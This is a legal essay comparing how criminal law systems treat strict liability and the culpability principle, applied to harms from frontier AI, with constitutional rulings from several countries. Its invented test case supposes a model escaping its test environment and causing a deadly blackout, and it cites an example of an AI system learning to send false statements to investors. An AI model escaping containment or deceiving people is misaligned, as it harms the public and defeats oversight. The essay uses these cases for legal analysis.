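# Strict Criminal Liability for Frontier AI Harms and the Principle of No Punishment Without Fault

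## What the culpability principle requires, and a test case

The culpability principle is the rule that the state may punish people only for what is their own fault. Its Latin name is *nulla poena sine culpa* ("no punishment without fault"), and German lawyers call it the *Schuldprinzip*. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, place it at the moral core of criminal law in common law countries such as England and Canada, where judges' decisions make up much of the law, and in civil law countries such as Germany, where the law comes mainly from codes.

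Strict criminal liability departs from the principle. It allows a court to convict without proof that the accused intended harm or was even careless, and it has traditionally been used for minor offences such as traffic violations and the sale of impure food. Some scholars now want to extend it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI developers should face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. An AI catastrophe could happen even though nobody at the company did anything blameworthy, so the proposal raises, in a severe form, the old question of whether the state may punish a company, or the people who run it, for a disaster that was not their fault.

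### Crime and the degrees of fault

A crime is conduct that the law forbids and for which the state may prosecute, convict and punish people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* notes that, even before the sentence, a conviction leaves a person with a criminal record and can bar them from voting, practising a profession or entering other countries. Most serious crimes combine a forbidden act or result with a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*.

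People intend a result when they act in order to bring it about. Civil law scholars usually describe intention as knowledge plus will, and many civil law systems extend it to someone who foresees a harm and goes ahead regardless. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Negligence doesn't require awareness of the risk, only that the person missed something that would have made a reasonable person stop.

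Writers disagree about whether negligence is bad enough for a criminal conviction. Some hold that nobody is culpable for a risk they never noticed. Others reply that people often miss risks because they are arrogant or don't care, and deserve blame for that. The dispute matters here because Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, expects most criminal cases involving AI systems to be about negligence.

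Rules of criminal liability differ in how much fault they require and who must prove it. The prosecutor may have to prove intent or recklessness, or only negligence. A rule more favorable to the prosecutor presumes negligence and requires the accused to disprove it. The strictest rule requires no fault, so the accused's care makes no difference.

The classic statement of the intermediate position is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city had hired a company to dispose of its refuse, and the company polluted the water by piling garbage over freshwater springs near a creek. The company was convicted, and prosecutors also charged the city under a statute against causing or permitting pollution. In such cases, courts had tended either to require a guilty mind or to convict on the act alone. Justice Dickson, writing for the court, recognised a "half-way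 house". The prosecutor must prove the forbidden act beyond reasonable doubt, but the accused has a due diligence defence if it shows that it probably took all reasonable care. The court ordered a new trial because nobody had yet examined whether the city had been careful.

Dickson shifted the burden because the accused generally knows what it did to prevent the breach and the prosecutor does not, especially when the accused is a large and complex corporation. The drawback is that a court may convict someone who was careful but can't prove it. Canada's Supreme Court later held that the shifted burden infringes the presumption of innocence and, according to Libman in *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?*, only barely found it justifiable.

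In the wider usage, strict criminal liability covers every offence for which the prosecutor need not prove intent, recklessness or negligence. Absolute liability is strict liability that also allows no defence of due care. Canadian lawyers use "strict liability" more narrowly, only for offences with a due diligence defence.

People who commit an absolute liability offence are often at fault anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore distinguishes formally strict liability, where the offence has no mental element, from substantively strict liability, where a person can commit the offence without being culpable. The culpability principle rules out only the substantive kind. If a court convicts a reckless polluter and a careful neighbour under the same absolute liability statute, only the reckless polluter deserves the conviction.

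Theorists also disagree about how much of an offence the defendant's fault must cover. A motorist may know that a manoeuvre is dangerous without foreseeing that it will kill anyone. Some theorists want a matching element of fault for each part of the offence, including the death. Others think that knowing about the danger is enough, because the risk of death is part of what made the driving wrong. This disagreement would matter a lot after an AI disaster, because the harm could be far out of proportion to the mistake behind it.

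### Whose fault counts

Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer or a company, answer for what another person did. It concerns whose act and whose fault the court looks at, while strict liability concerns whether fault matters.

Vicarious liability and absolute liability can each exist without the other. Suppose a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, who sues the driver's employer. The employer's liability is vicarious, but the cyclist still has to prove that the driver was careless. Now suppose a sole trader's own storage tank leaks, and the statute allows no defence. The trader's liability is absolute but not vicarious. A law that convicted a company for any harm caused by any employee, careless or not, would impose liability that is both vicarious and absolute.

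In the pollution case Dickson kept the two apart, holding that *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes an employer answer for its employees' acts, had "no application" to the defence. The court had to ask whether the accused itself had set up a proper system to prevent the offence and taken reasonable steps to make it work. For a corporation, the court had to look at the care taken by its "directing mind and will", the people senior enough for their acts to count as the company's own.

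### Why punishment should require fault

The most familiar reason for requiring fault is desert. Punishment deliberately makes someone worse off, and on this view people have a right not to be treated that way unless they have done wrong. A guilty verdict by itself also conveys to the public that the conduct reflects badly on the person, which a finding of civil liability does not. Convicting a blameless person therefore spreads a falsehood about them, which is a kind of official defamation.

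Another concern is fair warning. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued that criminal law should not ambush people, and that publishing clear rules is not enough to prevent this, because people sometimes have no idea what they are about to do. A host might offend a guest with a light-hearted remark, or a cook might blow all the fuses by turning on the oven. Rules against offending guests or blowing fuses could not have guided either of them. If fault is irrelevant, even a careful person can be convicted, and the only sure way to avoid conviction is to give up the activity.

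A further reason, with roots in Kant, is respect for persons. Sachoulidou argues that if courts relaxed the rules on causation so that somebody always answered for harm by an AI system, that person would become a mere means of reducing impunity.

These reasons fit a company less well than a human being. Nobody can imprison a company, and it has no dignity of its own to insult. But it can plan around clear rules, and a false verdict can ruin its reputation. Weigend reports in *Forms of Robot Liability* that critics of corporate punishment also argue that the fine ultimately falls on shareholders, creditors and employees, who cannot be blamed for what managers did. All of these reasons apply in full to a manager who faces prison.

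### The case against it in dangerous industries

Offences that require no proof of fault date from mid-nineteenth-century Britain, where judges accepted them for petty police matters out of expediency. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the arguments for such offences and rejected most of them.

One argument for absolute liability is that intention is nearly impossible to prove in most regulatory cases. An earlier Canadian court had warned that a statute requiring it would be a "legislative sieve". Another is that the public bears the danger, and operators will take more care if they know that ignorance and mistake are no excuse. Dickson answered that nobody had shown that absolute liability raises the standard of care. He asked why a company that already takes every reasonable precaution would take more if this would not help it in court. The objection has force, but it overlooks the possibility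 that such a company will do less of the dangerous activity. Dickson also thought absolute liability would save little court time, since judges hear evidence of diligence at sentencing anyway.

Defenders of absolute liability also said that the penalties were slight and the stigma small. By 1978 this was already doubtful. Fines that had once been $20 or $25 had grown to thousands, and the city's offence carried up to a year in prison on a second conviction. The argument fails for a catastrophe with mass deaths, because nobody would see that conviction as minor. Francis Sayre, whose 1933 article on public welfare offences the court relied on, thought it unsound to convict without fault where a substantial prison term was possible. Where the danger to the public was widespread and serious, he proposed shifting the burden of proof.

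The remaining argument is that the defendant chose the activity. The court came close to it when it observed that a city need not collect garbage, but takes on duties if it does. The philosopher Victor Tadros has a stronger version. Suppose a ban on guns saves lives only if it also covers people who would keep them safely. An owner who hangs a gun on the wall because it looks nice does no harm but could very easily have gone without it, and punishing this owner plausibly violates no right. If so, the state may sometimes punish the morally innocent.

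The example only partly applies to AI. The gun owner does what a public rule forbids. An AI developer under a strict liability offence would be doing something lawful, which would become a crime if it led to an outcome the developer had tried to prevent. The argument from choice supports bans and licences better than it supports punishing lawful activities that cause harm.

The remaining case for an exception concerns companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that heavy fines on corporations for breaking health and safety rules need not have any of the destructive effects of prison, and may protect a great many people. Whether that justifies conviction without culpability depends on how much protection the fines provide, which is an empirical question.

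### Punishment and compensation

The principle is compatible with strict civil liability, under which victims recover their losses without proving that anyone was careless. ("Civil" here means between private parties, not relating to civil law countries.) Compensation is meant to make good the victim's loss, so it could succeed even if it somehow left the defendant no worse off, whereas a punishment that left the offender no worse off would have failed. A court can also award compensation without condemning the defendant, simply to settle who must bear the loss.

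That is how product liability works in Europe. According to the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, one purpose of product liability is to place responsibility on those in the supply chain who are best able to reduce harm and insure against it. Several writers on AI also favour liability outside criminal law. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) generally prefer expanded civil liability to criminal liability for harm by AI. Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes strict non-criminal liability for breaches of technical and safety standards.

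Civil courts in some countries also punish, by awarding exemplary damages, and the objection to punishing the blameless applies to those awards as well. Compensation has a practical limit too, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

### Why AI strains the idea of fault

No court recognises a guilty mind in an AI system. The Law Commission notes that AI has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms that no legal system had granted personhood to an AI by November 2026. Abbott and Sarch think a coherent theory for punishing AI directly is possible, but they conclude that the drawbacks and the upheaval in the law would outweigh the benefits. Weigend objects that today's machines cannot feel punished or connect a sanction with something they did earlier. For now, the court therefore has to find fault in a human being or a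 company.

Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can act in ways they can neither foresee nor control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for this problem in 2004. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors with no human checking the messages. The system learns that false statements sell better, and sends them. English law makes it a crime to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know of any particular false statement, and it may have had good grounds to think the risk remote, in which case it was not reckless either.

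But unpredictability does not always help the defence. In negligence law, even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and courts do not require anyone to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. The Law Commission says that with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected". Some criminal lawyers go further and argue that the fault lies in the decision to release a system that one knows to be unpredictable. Nerantzi and Sartor call this approach "foreseeable unforeseeability". They see a difficulty for it in the doctrine of permitted risk. Under that doctrine, society tolerates the danger that remains after all required precautions because it values the activity, so running that risk is not a fault.

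Finally, many people contribute to an AI system. The Law Commission lists seven stages in making and running one, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product, and a different organisation may handle each. It can be impossible to find the decisive mistake, or to tell whether there was only one. Blame may then fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had. *Operational Agency* (2026) illustrates this with the case of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged the safety driver.

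None of this proves that the law must change. Often nobody is criminally liable for a harm, whether or not AI is involved, and Sachoulidou would rather accept a gap in responsibility than fill it with a conviction that breaches the culpability principle.

### The test case

An invented case makes it possible to compare legal systems on the same facts. A company is testing a new frontier model internally, before release. The model escapes from its test environment, the closed-off set of computers meant to contain it, and causes a power failure that lasts for weeks in several countries. Thousands of people die, and the losses come to $500 billion. (AI agents really did intrude into outside systems in 2026, with far smaller consequences.)

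In version A, the company took every reasonable precaution. In version B, its precautions were inadequate, but no individual is to blame, perhaps because each team reasonably relied on another to close the same gap. In version C, a manager overrode a written warning about the test.

The company's position under each rule would be roughly as follows.

| Rule | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
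| Prosecutor proves intent or recklessness | Acquittal | Acquittal, in most systems | Depends on whether the manager's fault counts as the company's |
| Prosecutor proves negligence | Acquittal | Depends on whether a company can be negligent when no individual is | Depends on whether the manager's fault counts as the company's |
| Negligence presumed, due diligence defence | Acquittal, if the company can prove its care | Probable conviction | Probable conviction |
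| Absolute liability | Conviction | Conviction | Conviction |

Conviction is easiest to reconcile with the principle in Version C. If the manager understood the warning and had no good reason to override it, the manager was reckless about an escape, though perhaps not about thousands of deaths. Convicting the company as well requires a rule that attributes the manager's fault to the company.

The result in version B depends on how a legal system finds fault in a company. Weigend distinguishes two theories. One treats certain decision-makers as the company's alter ego and attributes their acts to it, so the prosecution fails if none of them did wrong. The other bases liability on organisational fault, a defect in the company's own structure, supervision or precautions. On that theory the company in version B is at fault, and punishing it is compatible with the principle if one accepts that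 an organisation can be culpable in its own right. The due diligence defence could also succeed or fail depending on whether the court examines the whole system or only the care taken by the people at the top.

The culpability principle is most directly at stake in version A, because any punishment there falls on a blameless company. Version A excludes cases in which running the test was itself unreasonable, since calling it off would then have been a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. This answers the objection that no company that builds something this dangerous is blameless. A real court would find it hard to tell these cases apart, because there are still no well-defined standards of care for such systems. A prosecutor who is sure that a company was careless, or a company that was careful, may be unable to prove it.

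## Judgments of constitutional courts in civil law countries

Constitutional courts in several civil law countries treat the culpability principle as binding on parliament as well as on judges, although their constitutions hardly mention it. Germany's Basic Law does not state it explicitly, and Italy's constitution provides only that criminal responsibility is "personal". Judges had to derive the principle from broader guarantees such as human dignity or the rule of law, and their choice of guarantee affects what the principle forbids and whom it protects.

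### Germany

The leading German ruling is the Federal Constitutional Court's decision of 25 October 1966 in case 2 BvR 506/63 (usually cited as BVerfGE 20, 323). It concerned a firm that ran a book club, for which independent advertising companies recruited members. The civil courts penalised the firm for what those companies did, relying on section 890 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a court penalise a party that disobeys an order to refrain from something.

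The Federal Constitutional Court held that such a penalty, although outside the criminal code, is a reproach for breaking the law and therefore requires fault. Punishing someone for an event they were not responsible for would violate the rule of law. A company cannot act by itself, so only the fault of the people responsible for acting on its behalf can count against it. According to the summary in the Court's own list of decisions, a client is not in principle responsible for the unlawful conduct of an independent advertising company.

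The ruling forbids punishing a company merely because a contractor broke the law. The state can still punish a company for the fault of its own managers, which may include choosing or supervising a contractor badly. An AI developer that hired an outside firm to secure its test environment would be in much the same position as the book club.

In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2 BvE 2/08), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court based the culpability principle on human dignity. The case challenged Germany's approval of the Treaty of Lisbon, which widened the European Union's powers over criminal law. The court accepted the treaty but required a narrow reading of those powers. It reasoned that criminal law presupposes people who can choose freely between right and wrong, and that the guarantee of dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law allows the state to punish only culpable conduct. Because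 Article 79(3) makes the principles of Article 1 unamendable, the culpability principle is part of what the court calls Germany's constitutional identity, which neither a parliamentary supermajority nor the EU may override.

The judges cited three earlier decisions for the connection between the principle and Article 1, although *Europe as Transnational Law*, an article on European criminal law, describes this judgment as the first to make the connection explicitly. Protecting the principle against EU law was the more important step.

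An extradition case tested that protection six years later. In 1992 an Italian court had sentenced a United States citizen, in his absence, to 30 years in prison for participating in a criminal organisation and for importing and possessing cocaine. German police arrested him in 2014 on a European arrest warrant. He said he had not known about the trial and that an Italian appeal court would not normally hear new evidence. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf allowed the extradition, reasoning that new evidence there was "in any case not impossible".

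The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2 BvR 2735/14) reversed the Düsseldorf court's decision and sent the case back. The Constitutional Court reasoned that a criminal sentence expresses moral disapproval of the offender, which violates the offender's dignity unless a court has established individual blame. A court can establish blame reliably only if the accused has a real chance to present exonerating evidence, so the Düsseldorf judges should have investigated whether he would get that chance in Italy. The Constitutional Court did not have to set EU law aside, because it read the arrest warrant rules as requiring the same safeguards.

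The order itself forbids German authorities to surrender a person for punishment without checking serious indications that the person will lack those safeguards. Nobody argued that Italy had convicted the man under a rule that ignored fault. But under the order's reasoning, German courts could not comply if the EU told its members to imprison managers for AI disasters regardless of fault. They might also have to refuse to extradite a manager whom another country had convicted on that basis, although the court has not decided such a case.

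### Which elements fault must cover in Italy

Italy's Constitutional Court (Corte costituzionale) based the principle of no punishment without fault on the purpose of punishment. Its *Sentenza 364/1988*, published on 24 March 1988, arose from two minor prosecutions. In one, several people had carried out improvement works on farmland without a building permit, relying in good faith on decisions of the highest administrative court. In the other, a man had kept a radio, a video game and a pinball machine in his bar without a licence, after municipal officials assured him that everything was in order. Article 5 of the criminal code barred the defendants in both cases from pleading ignorance of the law, even if that ignorance was unavoidable.

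The court read two parts of Article 27 of the constitution together. One makes criminal responsibility personal, and the other requires punishment to aim at re-educating the offender. The judges argued that it makes no sense to re-educate someone who was not even negligent. Punishment without fault, they reasoned, could be legitimate only if its sole purpose were deterrence, which the constitution excludes because it would turn a human being into an instrument. They also cited the debates of 1946, in which the constitution's drafters recalled how the Fascist regime had persecuted the relatives and political associates of people who tried to kill Mussolini. The court struck down Article 5 so far as it denied an excuse for unavoidable ignorance.

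Under this reasoning, convicting blameless managers would be unconstitutional in Italy even if it were proven to prevent AI accidents.

But the 1988 judgment required fault, at least in the form of negligence, only for the "most significant" elements of an offence. The judges declined to ban what Italian lawyers call improper strict liability, where fault covers most of the offence but not some single, perhaps incidental, element. Courts would have to decide offence by offence which elements are the most significant.

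The same court soon tightened the test in Judgment 1085/1988, according to *Principi costituzionali in materia penale* (Manes, 2011), a study for the court's own research service. The case concerned the crime of taking something for brief use and then returning it, which carried a lighter penalty than ordinary theft. An accused who failed to return the thing lost the lighter penalty even if an accident or force majeure had prevented the return. The court struck this down, holding that fault must cover every element that helps make the conduct wrong, and that the accused must also deserve blame for each. It exempted only elements that lie outside the prohibition, an exemption that became important for the design of offences discussed below.

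Judgment 322/2007 concerned a rule that barred people accused of sexual offences against children under 14 from pleading a mistake about the child's age. The court saw an undoubted conflict with the culpability principle. It dismissed the question as inadmissible because the request did not fit the arguments behind it, but told judges to read the rule as allowing an excuse for unavoidable mistakes. It also refused to weigh the principle against competing interests, even those of constitutional rank, in a case about protecting children, where the temptation to make an exception is strong. An AI catastrophe would create a similar temptation on a larger scale, but the court's reasoning gives no support for an exception based on scale.

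### Minor offences in France

French law divides offences into *crimes*, *délits* and *contraventions*, from most to least serious. The category was important in the Constitutional Council's decision 99-411 DC of 16 June 1999. Members of parliament had challenged a road safety law that made the registered owner of a vehicle pay the fine for certain offences, such as speeding, when nobody had identified the driver. The owner could avoid the fine by proving theft or another event of force majeure, or by providing evidence that someone else was driving.

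The Council upheld the rule. It reasoned that, under the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, the state may punish people only for their own acts and may not normally presume guilt. Parliament may exceptionally create a presumption of guilt, notably for *contraventions*, if the accused can rebut it and defend themselves properly, and if the facts make it reasonably likely that they were responsible. The Council still found a personal failing in this case, because an owner who offers no explanation has either declined to help establish the truth or failed to keep an eye on the vehicle.

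The same law turned a repeated, very serious speeding offence into a *délit*. The Council held that the definition of a *délit* must include a mental element, either intention or a lesser form of fault, as well as the act. The new provision did not mention a mental element, but the Council upheld it by requiring judges to apply the criminal code's general rule that there is no *crime* or *délit* without intention unless the law provides otherwise.

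France therefore tolerates presumed guilt only for minor offences, such as those punished by traffic fines. No parliament would classify causing thousands of deaths as a *contravention*, the lowest category of offence, so an absolute liability offence of causing an AI disaster would fail for lack of a mental element, unless judges read one into it as the Council did here.

### Employers and companies in South Korea and Japan

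The Korean and Japanese cases bear most directly on vicarious criminal liability for companies. Many statutes in both countries contain dual-punishment clauses. When an employee commits an offence in the course of business, these clauses punish both the employee and the employer, whether an individual or a company.

On 29 November 2007, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a clause that punished business owners when their employees treated patients for profit without a licence (case 2005Hun-Ka10). The clause, part of a law on public health crimes, made the owner liable to the same penalty as the employee, up to life imprisonment, whether or not the owner knew of the offence or had supervised the employee badly. The court derived the culpability principle from both the rule of law and the constitutional guarantee of human dignity. It considered reading a requirement of negligent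 supervision into the clause, but the leading opinion found that the wording did not allow this.

That case involved a human owner, but on 30 July 2009 the court extended the result to companies in a group of cases that included 2008Hun-Ka14, on gambling and similar businesses. The court accepted that there may be a strong need to sanction companies directly. But it said that if parliament chooses criminal punishment, it must respect the constitutional limits on punishment, and that a company that did nothing wrong in supervising its staff has no fault of its own. Parliament responded by adding a defence to many statutes for employers that were not negligent in their care and supervision.

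The court treats the company's own representative differently. In a decision of 29 July 2010 (2009Hun-Ka25), it upheld the automatic punishment of a company for offences by the person who legally represents it. The court reasoned that a company acts through such people, so their intention and negligence are the company's own. The company is therefore punished for its own fault, and no separate failure of supervision is necessary. The distinction resembles the German court's focus in 1966 on the people who act responsibly for a company. One odd result is that a company with excellent controls over its chief executive is still guilty if the chief executive evades them.

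Japan's Supreme Court had dealt with the same kind of clause fifty years earlier. On 27 November 1957 its Grand Bench heard the case of an employer whose staff had evaded a tax on admissions to entertainment. The clause did not mention fault, but the judges held that it presumes the employer was negligent in choosing or supervising the staff, and that the employer escapes conviction by proving it took the necessary care. On 26 March 1965 the court applied the same reading to companies whose employees, rather than representatives, commit the offence.

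Both courts therefore reject absolute vicarious liability, though they treat uncertainty about fault differently. The Japanese court's reading works much like the Canadian due diligence defence, and under either one a careful company with poor records may be unable to prove its care. The Korean court invalidated the clauses and left parliament to write better ones.

### Whether companies enjoy the principle

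If the culpability principle rests on human dignity, it is hard to see how a company could invoke it. The German judgments of 2009 and 2015 describe a spiritual and moral being with free will, which a company is not. The Federal Constitutional Court reached this conclusion about a related right in 1997, when it refused to let a radio broadcaster rely on the privilege against self-incrimination, largely because that privilege protects dignity. It added that a regulatory fine against a legal person expresses neither guilt nor ethical disapproval. *Der nemo tenetur-Grundsatz* (Dannecker, 2015) discusses the dispute about the privilege in cartel fine proceedings, where EU investigators have wide powers against companies.

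In the 1966 order, however, a company invoked the culpability principle and won. The court relied on the rule of law and the general freedom to act. Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends fundamental rights to domestic companies as far as the nature of the right allows, and a company can have a right to be free from arbitrary state action. The later dignity cases kept this basis for the principle. The Federal Constitutional Court stated in 2015 that the principle is "at the same time" a requirement of the rule of law, because justice demands that a punishment fit both the offence and the offender's guilt. Similarly, when the Korean court turned from human employers to companies in 2009, it derived the principle from the rule of law and from the rule that only a statute can create a crime, without relying on dignity.

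The better view is therefore that the principle protects companies, but only through the rule of law. The German court based the principle's protection against constitutional amendment and EU law on human dignity, so a company's protection may be easier to remove than a manager's. However, Article 79(3) also protects the principles of Article 20, from which the court derives the rule of law, and no ruling has settled how much of a company's protection this covers.

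According to Laue (2010), in *Die strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit von Verbänden*, most German scholars long went further from the same premise and held that a company cannot act, be guilty or be punished in the proper sense. They reasoned that guilt means choosing wrong when one could have chosen right, which only humans can do. In 1953 a national congress of German lawyers voted by a large majority against criminal penalties for companies. Germany still has none, and in *Sanktionen für Unternehmen bei Straftaten und Ordnungswidrigkeiten* the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, attribute this to the culpability principle. On this view, the principle rules out criminal punishment of companies even when their managers are guilty, though regulators may still fine them.

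The premise can be challenged. Laue himself notes that lawyers regarded corporations as possible offenders until the end of the eighteenth century. Dubber (2015) calls the traditional account misleading and incomplete, and Kubiciel, in *Geschichts- und Begriffspolitik in der Debatte um das Unternehmensstrafrecht*, argues that companies are not lifeless fictions, because they develop a personality that does not depend on particular individuals. Günther (2015), in *Nulla poena sine culpa and corporate personhood*, traces the dispute to two nineteenth-century jurists. Friedrich Carl von Savigny saw the legal person as an artificial device for holding property, with no will that criminal law could judge, while Otto von Gierke saw it as a real entity that wills and acts through its officers, as a person acts through mouth and hands. Günther also discusses the philosophers Christian List and Philip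 Pettit, who defend the middle position that a group can be an agent without being a mysterious entity over and above its members.

The constitutional cases do not depend on who wins this argument. The 1966 order denies that a company can act by itself but still allows the state to penalise it for the fault of its responsible people. The culpability principle would also protect a blameless company on either theory, because a careful company is innocent if companies can be guilty, and no company may be punished criminally if they cannot. Absolute criminal liability for companies is possible only if the principle does not apply to them, and no court described so far has held that without imposing another limit in its place.

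The closest judgment comes from the Austrian Constitutional Court (2016), which upheld a statute that makes companies criminally responsible for offences by certain people connected with them (G 497/2015, 2 December 2016). The court applied a test of reasonableness, under which a law may not make a legal person answer for something with which it has no connection, or for circumstances outside its sphere of interest and influence. A sufficient connection between the company and the individual whose conduct the law attributes to it satisfies the constitution. An AI model that escapes from its developer's own computers is plainly within the developer's sphere. But the court approved responsibility for unlawful and culpable conduct by a human being, so the judgment does not support convicting a company when every human involved behaved properly.

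Manes reports that in 2005 Italy's constitutional court struck down a rule that took licence points from a vehicle's owner when nobody had identified the driver, but kept the fine for an owner who failed to name the driver. The court regarded liability of this kind as acceptable for purely financial sanctions but not for personal ones. This hints that strict liability may be more acceptable for companies, which pay only in money. But these sanctions were administrative, and the court has generally kept the culpability principle for criminal ones.

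### Objective conditions of punishability

Civil law codes contain objective conditions of punishability, which are results that must occur before the state can punish the conduct, but for which the offender need not be at fault. A legislature could use such a condition to respond to the scale of an AI disaster while still requiring fault for the conduct.

Section 231 of the German Criminal Code is a standard example. Anyone who culpably takes part in a brawl faces up to three years in prison, but only if somebody dies or suffers grave injury. The prosecutor need not show that the accused struck the fatal blow or could have foreseen a death. Section 323a applies to people who intentionally or negligently get so drunk that they are not, or may not be, responsible for an unlawful act they then commit. They face up to five years in prison for getting drunk, and their fault need not extend to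 the later act.

Laue describes a version for businesses in section 130 of the German law on regulatory offences. An owner who intentionally or negligently fails to supervise the business properly can be fined if someone then breaches a duty of the business and proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it harder. The owner need not have foreseen that breach. Article 44 of the Italian Criminal Code states the general rule that, where the law makes punishment depend on a condition, the offender is liable even without having wanted the condition to occur.

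An AI offence could follow the same pattern. The law would prohibit intentionally or negligently running a dangerous test without prescribed containment measures, and allow punishment only if the model escaped and caused serious harm. Prosecutors would have to prove fault in creating the risk, but not that anyone foresaw the resulting harm, such as a blackout across several countries. Proving that foresight would often be the hardest part of a case.

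Critics object that such offences impose strict liability in disguise. Getting drunk at home is legal in Germany, and five years in prison is hard to explain except as punishment for what the drunk person did afterwards, which by definition was not their fault. Some German judges and scholars have therefore wanted the offence to require that the drinker was at least generally aware that drinking might lead to trouble. The AI offence would raise the same worry. If ten laboratories ran the same test equally carelessly and one caused a disaster, only that one would face conviction.

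The usual reply is that requiring harm can only help the accused. Parliament could have punished all ten laboratories for the careless test, but it spares the nine that caused no harm. This is convincing if the careless test would deserve the same penalty even if no one had died. It fails if parliament sets the penalty to reflect the deaths, because the sentence then punishes a result that the laboratory's fault does not cover.

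German law partly reflects this limit. Taking part in a fatal brawl carries at most three years in prison, whereas inflicting an injury that causes death normally carries at least three, and the prosecutor must prove at least negligence about the death. Section 323a is harder to defend because the punishment for getting drunk closely follows the act committed while drunk. It may not exceed the penalty for that act, a cap that also helps the accused.

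Italian judges would be more sceptical of the design. Judgment 1085/1988 exempts a condition from the fault requirement only if it is external to what the law prohibits. A common example is a court's declaration of bankruptcy, which must occur before the state can punish certain frauds on creditors, although the wrong lies in the fraud. Mass death is not external to a ban on careless AI tests, because the ban exists to prevent it. An Italian court would therefore probably require negligence about the harm as well. Article 44 allows this, since it removes only the requirement that the offender wanted the event.

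That need not invalidate the offence, since negligence does not require foreseeing the exact course of a disaster. A company that breaks a containment rule written to stop models from escaping and damaging infrastructure can hardly claim that such damage was unforeseeable.

### The test case under these rulings

In version A, where the company took every reasonable precaution, none of these courts would allow a manager to be sent to prison. The German and Italian rulings forbid it most firmly, whatever the death toll. The offence with an objective condition would not help the prosecutor either, because nobody was at fault in creating the risk. The company would also escape criminal conviction. In South Korea it would do so because it was not itself at fault, and in Japan it can rebut the presumption of negligence if its records are good enough. Germany has no criminal penalties for companies,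 and the 1966 order would block any substitute that amounted to punishment. The Italian rulings concern human beings, so they leave more room for a purely financial penalty on the company than for imprisoning its managers.

In Version B, the company's precautions were inadequate but no individual was to blame. This case is difficult for the German approach, which counts only the fault of responsible people and so leaves the company unpunished. The Korean and Japanese clauses also fail here, because they apply only if an employee or representative has committed an offence. The Korean court's reasoning seems to allow parliament to create a new offence based on the company's own negligence. The German wording of 1966 makes that harder, unless courts accept organisational fault.

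In version C a manager overrode a written warning about the test, and the principle permits the manager's conviction in all five countries. How serious the offence may be depends on what the warning was about. If it mentioned a possible escape into the power grid, the manager's fault can cover the deaths, as the Italian court requires. If it mentioned only a risk to the company's own data, a conviction for the deaths would be doubtful in Italy, but an offence on the German model could still punish the careless test, with a modest maximum sentence. The company's position depends on the manager's rank. In South Korea a legal representative's fault is automatically the company's, but for anyone lower down the prosecutor must show that the company supervised its staff badly. In Japan the company would have to prove that it supervised them well.

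## How civil law statutes punish companies while keeping fault

The constitutional courts left parliaments free to punish companies that are themselves at fault, so a statute has to define what counts as a company's fault. It can attribute a person's fault to the company, usually a senior manager's, or rely on the company's own organisational fault. Most European statutes combine the two, which matters most in version B of the test case, where no individual is to blame.

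### Fines on companies in Germany

Germany's Administrative Offences Act (*Ordnungswidrigkeitengesetz*) allows courts and authorities to fine companies instead of imposing criminal penalties. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain, section 30 permits a fine when someone with powers of management or control has culpably committed a crime or a regulatory offence. The offence must have breached one of the company's duties, or have enriched the company or been meant to. Because section 30 does not require the company to be badly run, good compliance is no defence, although the Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that it can reduce the fine.

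Junior staff commit many offences without any manager taking part. Prosecutors can then use section 130, which makes it an offence to fail to supervise a business properly. If a company owns the business, its managers have the duty to supervise. Suppose an engineer breaks a containment rule that carries a legal penalty, and proper supervision would have made this harder. A manager who negligently failed to supervise has committed an offence under section 130, even if the manager knew nothing about what the engineer did. Section 30 then allows a fine on the company for the manager's fault.

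German courts don't need to know which manager was at fault, as long as they are sure that one of them was. This solves the problem of proving who was at fault, but it doesn't help in version B, where no manager was. Such cases would be rare, though. If two teams each relied on the other to close a gap, a prosecutor would argue that some manager should have decided whose job it was.

The punitive part of the fine is small. In April 2024 the ceiling was €10 million if the manager's crime was intentional and €5 million if it was negligent. A court may exceed the ceiling to take away what the company gained. In 2018, prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion over its manipulated diesel engines. Only €5 million of this punished the failure of supervision, and the other €995 million took away the company's economic gain.

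If there is no fine, a court can still confiscate the proceeds. Confiscation requires an unlawful act but not a culpable offender, because it is meant to stop the company from keeping money it should never have had. German courts can therefore take very large sums without proof of guilt, but no more than the company gained. A developer whose model escapes from a test gains nothing from the escape, except perhaps what it saved on precautions. Even in version C, where a manager ignored a warning, the company might pay little more than €10 million for a disaster that cost $500 billion.

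### The failed German bill

The German justice ministry drafted a law on corporate sanctions in 2019, and the government sent it to the upper house of parliament in August 2020. The law would have raised the maximum sanction to 10 percent of annual turnover for companies with turnover above €100 million. The government called the new measures "sanctions" rather than "punishment", but the argument over guilt continued.

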